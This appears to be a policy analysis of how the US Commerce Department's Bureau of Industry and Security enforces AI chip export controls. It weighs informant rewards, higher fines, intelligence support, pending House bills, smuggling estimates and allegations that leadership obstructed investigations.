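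Nvidia has begun to do more compliance work itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that the company is hiring a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for intelligence and national security, all reporting to its chief executive. Nvidia has also told neocloud customers to limit their Chinese clients to 49 percent. A large data center could meet this limit and still exceed the November rule's threshold of about 750 H100 chips. At a site with 5,000 H100s, 49 percent would be 2,450, more than three times the threshold.

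An analyst would save time only by trusting the companies' answers, and spot checks on the alerts the companies close would use up some of the time saved.

### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations. An informant whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. BIS would have to set up a secure website for reports, and fines would pay for the rewards and the program. Credible reports would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days, and informants would get updates every 30 days, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026).

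The model for rewarding informants is the Securities and Exchange Commission's program for financial fraud. IAPS credits that program with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. CNAS estimates the penalties since 2011 from the $2.2 billion paid in rewards. They total about $7 billion if every informant received 30 percent, or $22 billion if every informant received 10 percent. Some of these penalties would have been imposed without a tip, so neither source's figures measure what the rewards added.

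There is some evidence that insiders would report chip violations. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip. An insider could also reveal who rents a data center's computing power, which location signals cannot show.

BIS already has more leads than it can pursue, which is an objection to seeking more from informants. IAPS answers that informants' leads would be better, because they would come with context and evidence, and that BIS could spend some of the fines on investigating them. This answer is persuasive on agents' time, because if an insider's documents cut a case from 300 hours to 200, the present agents could finish about 139 chip cases a year instead of 92.

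The case for tips is less persuasive for analysts, who would have to check them. If 200 tips about chips arrived in a year and each took 12 hours to check, analysts would have time for about 530 alerts instead of 730. The 60-day deadline for tips would make this worse, because tracking alerts have no deadline and would have to wait.

The fund's income would also be unpredictable. As introduced, the act let it receive only civil penalties, not criminal ones. BIS imposed $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025 but only $6.5 million the year before. IAPS expects the program to need one or two years to build up enough money. IAPS would also limit what BIS can spend the fund on, so that the agency has no incentive to seek unjust penalties for revenue.

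BIS's funding law already allows it to pay informants, and the Treasury Department pays for tips about sanctions violations and money laundering. But IAPS notes that a tip qualifies for a Treasury reward only if Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a civil fine from BIS alone does not count. CNAS proposes letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty. Private lawyers would then do much of an agent's work, though someone would still have to show that the export needed a license.

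### Higher penalties

Peters wants Congress to raise the maximum civil fine. He compared it with the maximum under the rules for weapons exports, about $1.2 million per transaction.

Raising the fixed maximum fine to $1.2 million would change little for AI chips, because BIS can already fine a company twice the value of the transaction. At $40,000 per chip, that exceeds the present fixed maximum of $374,000 for any sale of five or more chips, and the higher maximum would make a difference only for sales of fewer than 15. To raise the limit for larger sales, Congress would have to let BIS fine companies more than twice the transaction's value. The present limit does sometimes restrict the fine, as when Applied Materials paid the legal maximum.

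Fines set at a higher multiple of the chips' value could deter companies that expect to be able to pay. If a reseller makes a 30 percent profit on diverted chips, a fine of twice their value outweighs that profit only if the chance of having to pay is above 15 percent. With a fine of four times the value, the chance would only have to be above 7.5 percent. The threat of prison and confiscation adds to the deterrent, but a shell company with no assets can ignore any fine.

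Higher fines could reduce the number of violations and might lead more companies to report their own mistakes, but they would not give BIS more hours to investigate alerts.

### Help from intelligence agencies

BIS could quickly investigate more alerts by borrowing analysts from other agencies. A proposal published in Lawfare would place specialists from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency alongside BIS's enforcement staff to map smuggling routes, expose shell companies and track suspected Chinese buyers.

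If BIS's analysts spent a tenth of their time on chips, their work would amount to only about five and a half full-time jobs. Borrowing three analysts to work full time on desk reviews would therefore raise the number of alerts investigated from about 730 to about 1,130, if all the overseas posts were working. A fourth would add little, because agents would then run out of time.

CNAS (2025) expects intelligence support to help in the near term but says BIS will still need more resources, including secure facilities and classified workstations. The borrowed analysts would have to find unclassified evidence for what they learned from secret sources before an agent could use it in an ordinary court case.

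### Where the bills stand

On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved many export control bills. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors tighter controls on China, had urged members to support 15 of them. The votes below come from the committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), and the last column gives the likely effect on chip alerts.

| Bill | What it would do | Vote | Likely effect on alerts |
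|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4505 | Require at least 30 export control officers | 41–3 | More visits |
| H.R. 4920 | Modernize BIS's information systems | 39–5 | Faster desk reviews |
| H.R. 7003 | Let BIS appoint highly qualified experts | 42–2 | Could speed up license determinations |
| H.R. 6322 | Reward and protect informants | 43–1 | Better leads, but more of them |
| H.R. 5853 | Raise civil penalties | 44–0 | No added capacity |
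| H.R. 8202 | Extend the time limit for cases to ten years | 44–0 | Fewer cases lost to delay |
| H.R. 8169 | Speed up decisions on the Entity List | 44–0 | Quicker action after an investigation |
| H.R. 8288 | Help companies comply | 39–5 | Possibly fewer accidental violations |
| H.R. 8289 | Speed up license decisions | 44–0 | Could take staff away from alerts |

The informant bill has advanced furthest. The Congressional Record (2026) shows a revised version on the Senate floor on May 20, and the Senate passed it unanimously. In June it was pending in the House, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) on whistleblower.law, the website of lawyers who represent informants.

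None of the nine bills is among the three chip measures that Eastland names as cleared for the defense bill. Any that has not become law by January 3 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The large committee majorities suggest that they could do so, but committee votes do not provide money. H.R. 4505, for example, would have little effect if Congress required 30 officers but funded only 25.

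### Industry's objections

Chip companies have questioned both the cost of stricter enforcement and the need for it. In November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged Congress to leave the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. The industry's claim that tracking might be infeasible is now hard to defend, because Nvidia is requiring some customers to use software that can do it. The objection about cost is stronger. Companies that GAO interviewed about the chip rules in 2024 complained about legal and compliance costs, and some had redesigned products or dropped customers.

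Companies also worry that rewards would encourage employees to make false reports or to bypass internal complaint systems. In the securities program, informants swear that their information is true, and the commission bans those who file frivolous reports. According to IAPS, three quarters of informants in fiscal year 2021 had first raised the problem inside their company.

The scale of smuggling is more uncertain. Nvidia says its inspections at Megaspeed found no diversion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House lawmakers in early December that he knew of no export violations. CNAS estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It reached this range by simulating smuggling through small resellers that move a few chips at a time and through front companies that buy large numbers for supposed data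 centers.

As a check, CNAS found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been offering the same chips. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cites a later, higher estimate by the research group Epoch of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips over 2024 and 2025.

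These estimates matter for BIS because the earlier example assumed that smugglers would take only 10,000 tracked chips a year. If they took 140,000, at 200 per site, there would be 700 real diversions to investigate, while the present agents could finish about 92 chip cases. At 2,000 chips per site, there would be 70 diversions. It would therefore help BIS to know whether smugglers rely more on small resellers or large front companies, even if the total number of smuggled chips remained uncertain.

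### Whether leadership is the real limit

More investigators will not produce more results if their superiors stop the cases. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites four anonymous people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm, who allege that in 2025 Lutnick and Kessler regularly obstructed inquiries into foreign companies suspected of selling chips to China. One said officials had cut down 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips. Several said frustrated investigators began sending leads to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation that he interfered in cases "completely false".

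BIS would open 59 chip cases in a year if it handled 730 alerts. About that many investigations stalled, if the source's number is right. The claim is hard to check because BIS does not publish its open cases and the sources may have their own grievances. Better evidence may come from the inspector general, who opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on November 20, according to RedState.

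Public records support one part of the insiders' account. Former officials told CBS that additions to the Entity List had stopped completely, and the Federal Register shows none between October 9, 2025, and the addition of Megaspeed in November 2026, a gap of more than 13 months. CBS later reported an 18-month gap, which doesn't fit those dates. Adding a company to the list takes far less staff time than a prosecution, so a shortage of agents cannot easily explain the gap.

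Miller Chevalier, a law firm, attributes the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to trade negotiations with China. If the government wanted to avoid provoking China during the talks, that would also have discouraged new listings. A backlog of decisions awaiting senior officials may also have delayed listings. Former staff told CBS that Kessler insisted on approving even minor matters, and three senior posts at BIS were vacant in November, including the second-ranking job in Export Enforcement.

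BIS's problems began before its present leadership. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded in June that BIS "has not taken adequate action" to enforce controls for China and Hong Kong, based on site visits from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS agreed with the office's recommendations, according to a former inspector general at another agency (Salehi 2026). In 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that Congress must give BIS more resources and that BIS should make full use of its existing powers, Newsday reported.

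Both limits can apply at once. If BIS's leaders let only half of the chip cases go ahead, the present agents would finish 46 a year instead of 92. Adding the 228 agents from the 2027 request would raise the total to about 103, only 11 more than the present agents could finish if leaders let every case go ahead. Letting every case go ahead would therefore achieve nearly as much as adding the new agents, and would cost almost nothing.

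RedState argues that Congress should find out how BIS used its existing agents, including those it sent to guard Lutnick, before paying for more. But new agents take about a year to become useful, and waiting would add to that delay. Congress could instead approve the money now and require BIS to report how many chip cases it opened, closed and referred elsewhere, and who decided to close them.

### Licenses and guidance

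The 2027 budget request includes heavy spending on enforcement but nothing specifically for the backlog of license applications or guidance for exporters, as Mondaq points out. Even the 38 engineers requested for the licensing arm would mainly support investigations. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported in April that licensing delays, departing staff and a lack of policy direction were also holding back lawful chip exports.

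Unclear rules also make alerts harder to resolve, because an analyst has to work out whether an unusual shipment was unlawful. The companies that GAO interviewed found the chip rules broad, complex and hard to interpret, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Details Progress, Challenges in Semiconductor Export Controls*. Some said BIS had improved over time but should publish proposed rules for comment before they take effect. In November 2026, BIS again issued a major chip rule without first publishing a proposed version for comment.

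Guidance also takes staff time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* counts 35,516 telephone and email inquiries from exporters, about 15 percent more than the year before. H.R. 8288 would add to this work by requiring an annual conference and outreach on new rules, according to Rep. Amo's office. The effort might be worthwhile if it prevented violations that analysts and agents would otherwise have to investigate.

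Faster licensing could reduce the number of alerts BIS investigates. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Rep. Gregory Meeks's office, 2026) describes a licensing bill that would direct BIS to decide applications within 90 days. If Congress set that deadline without paying for more analysts and engineers, BIS could meet it by letting chip alerts wait.
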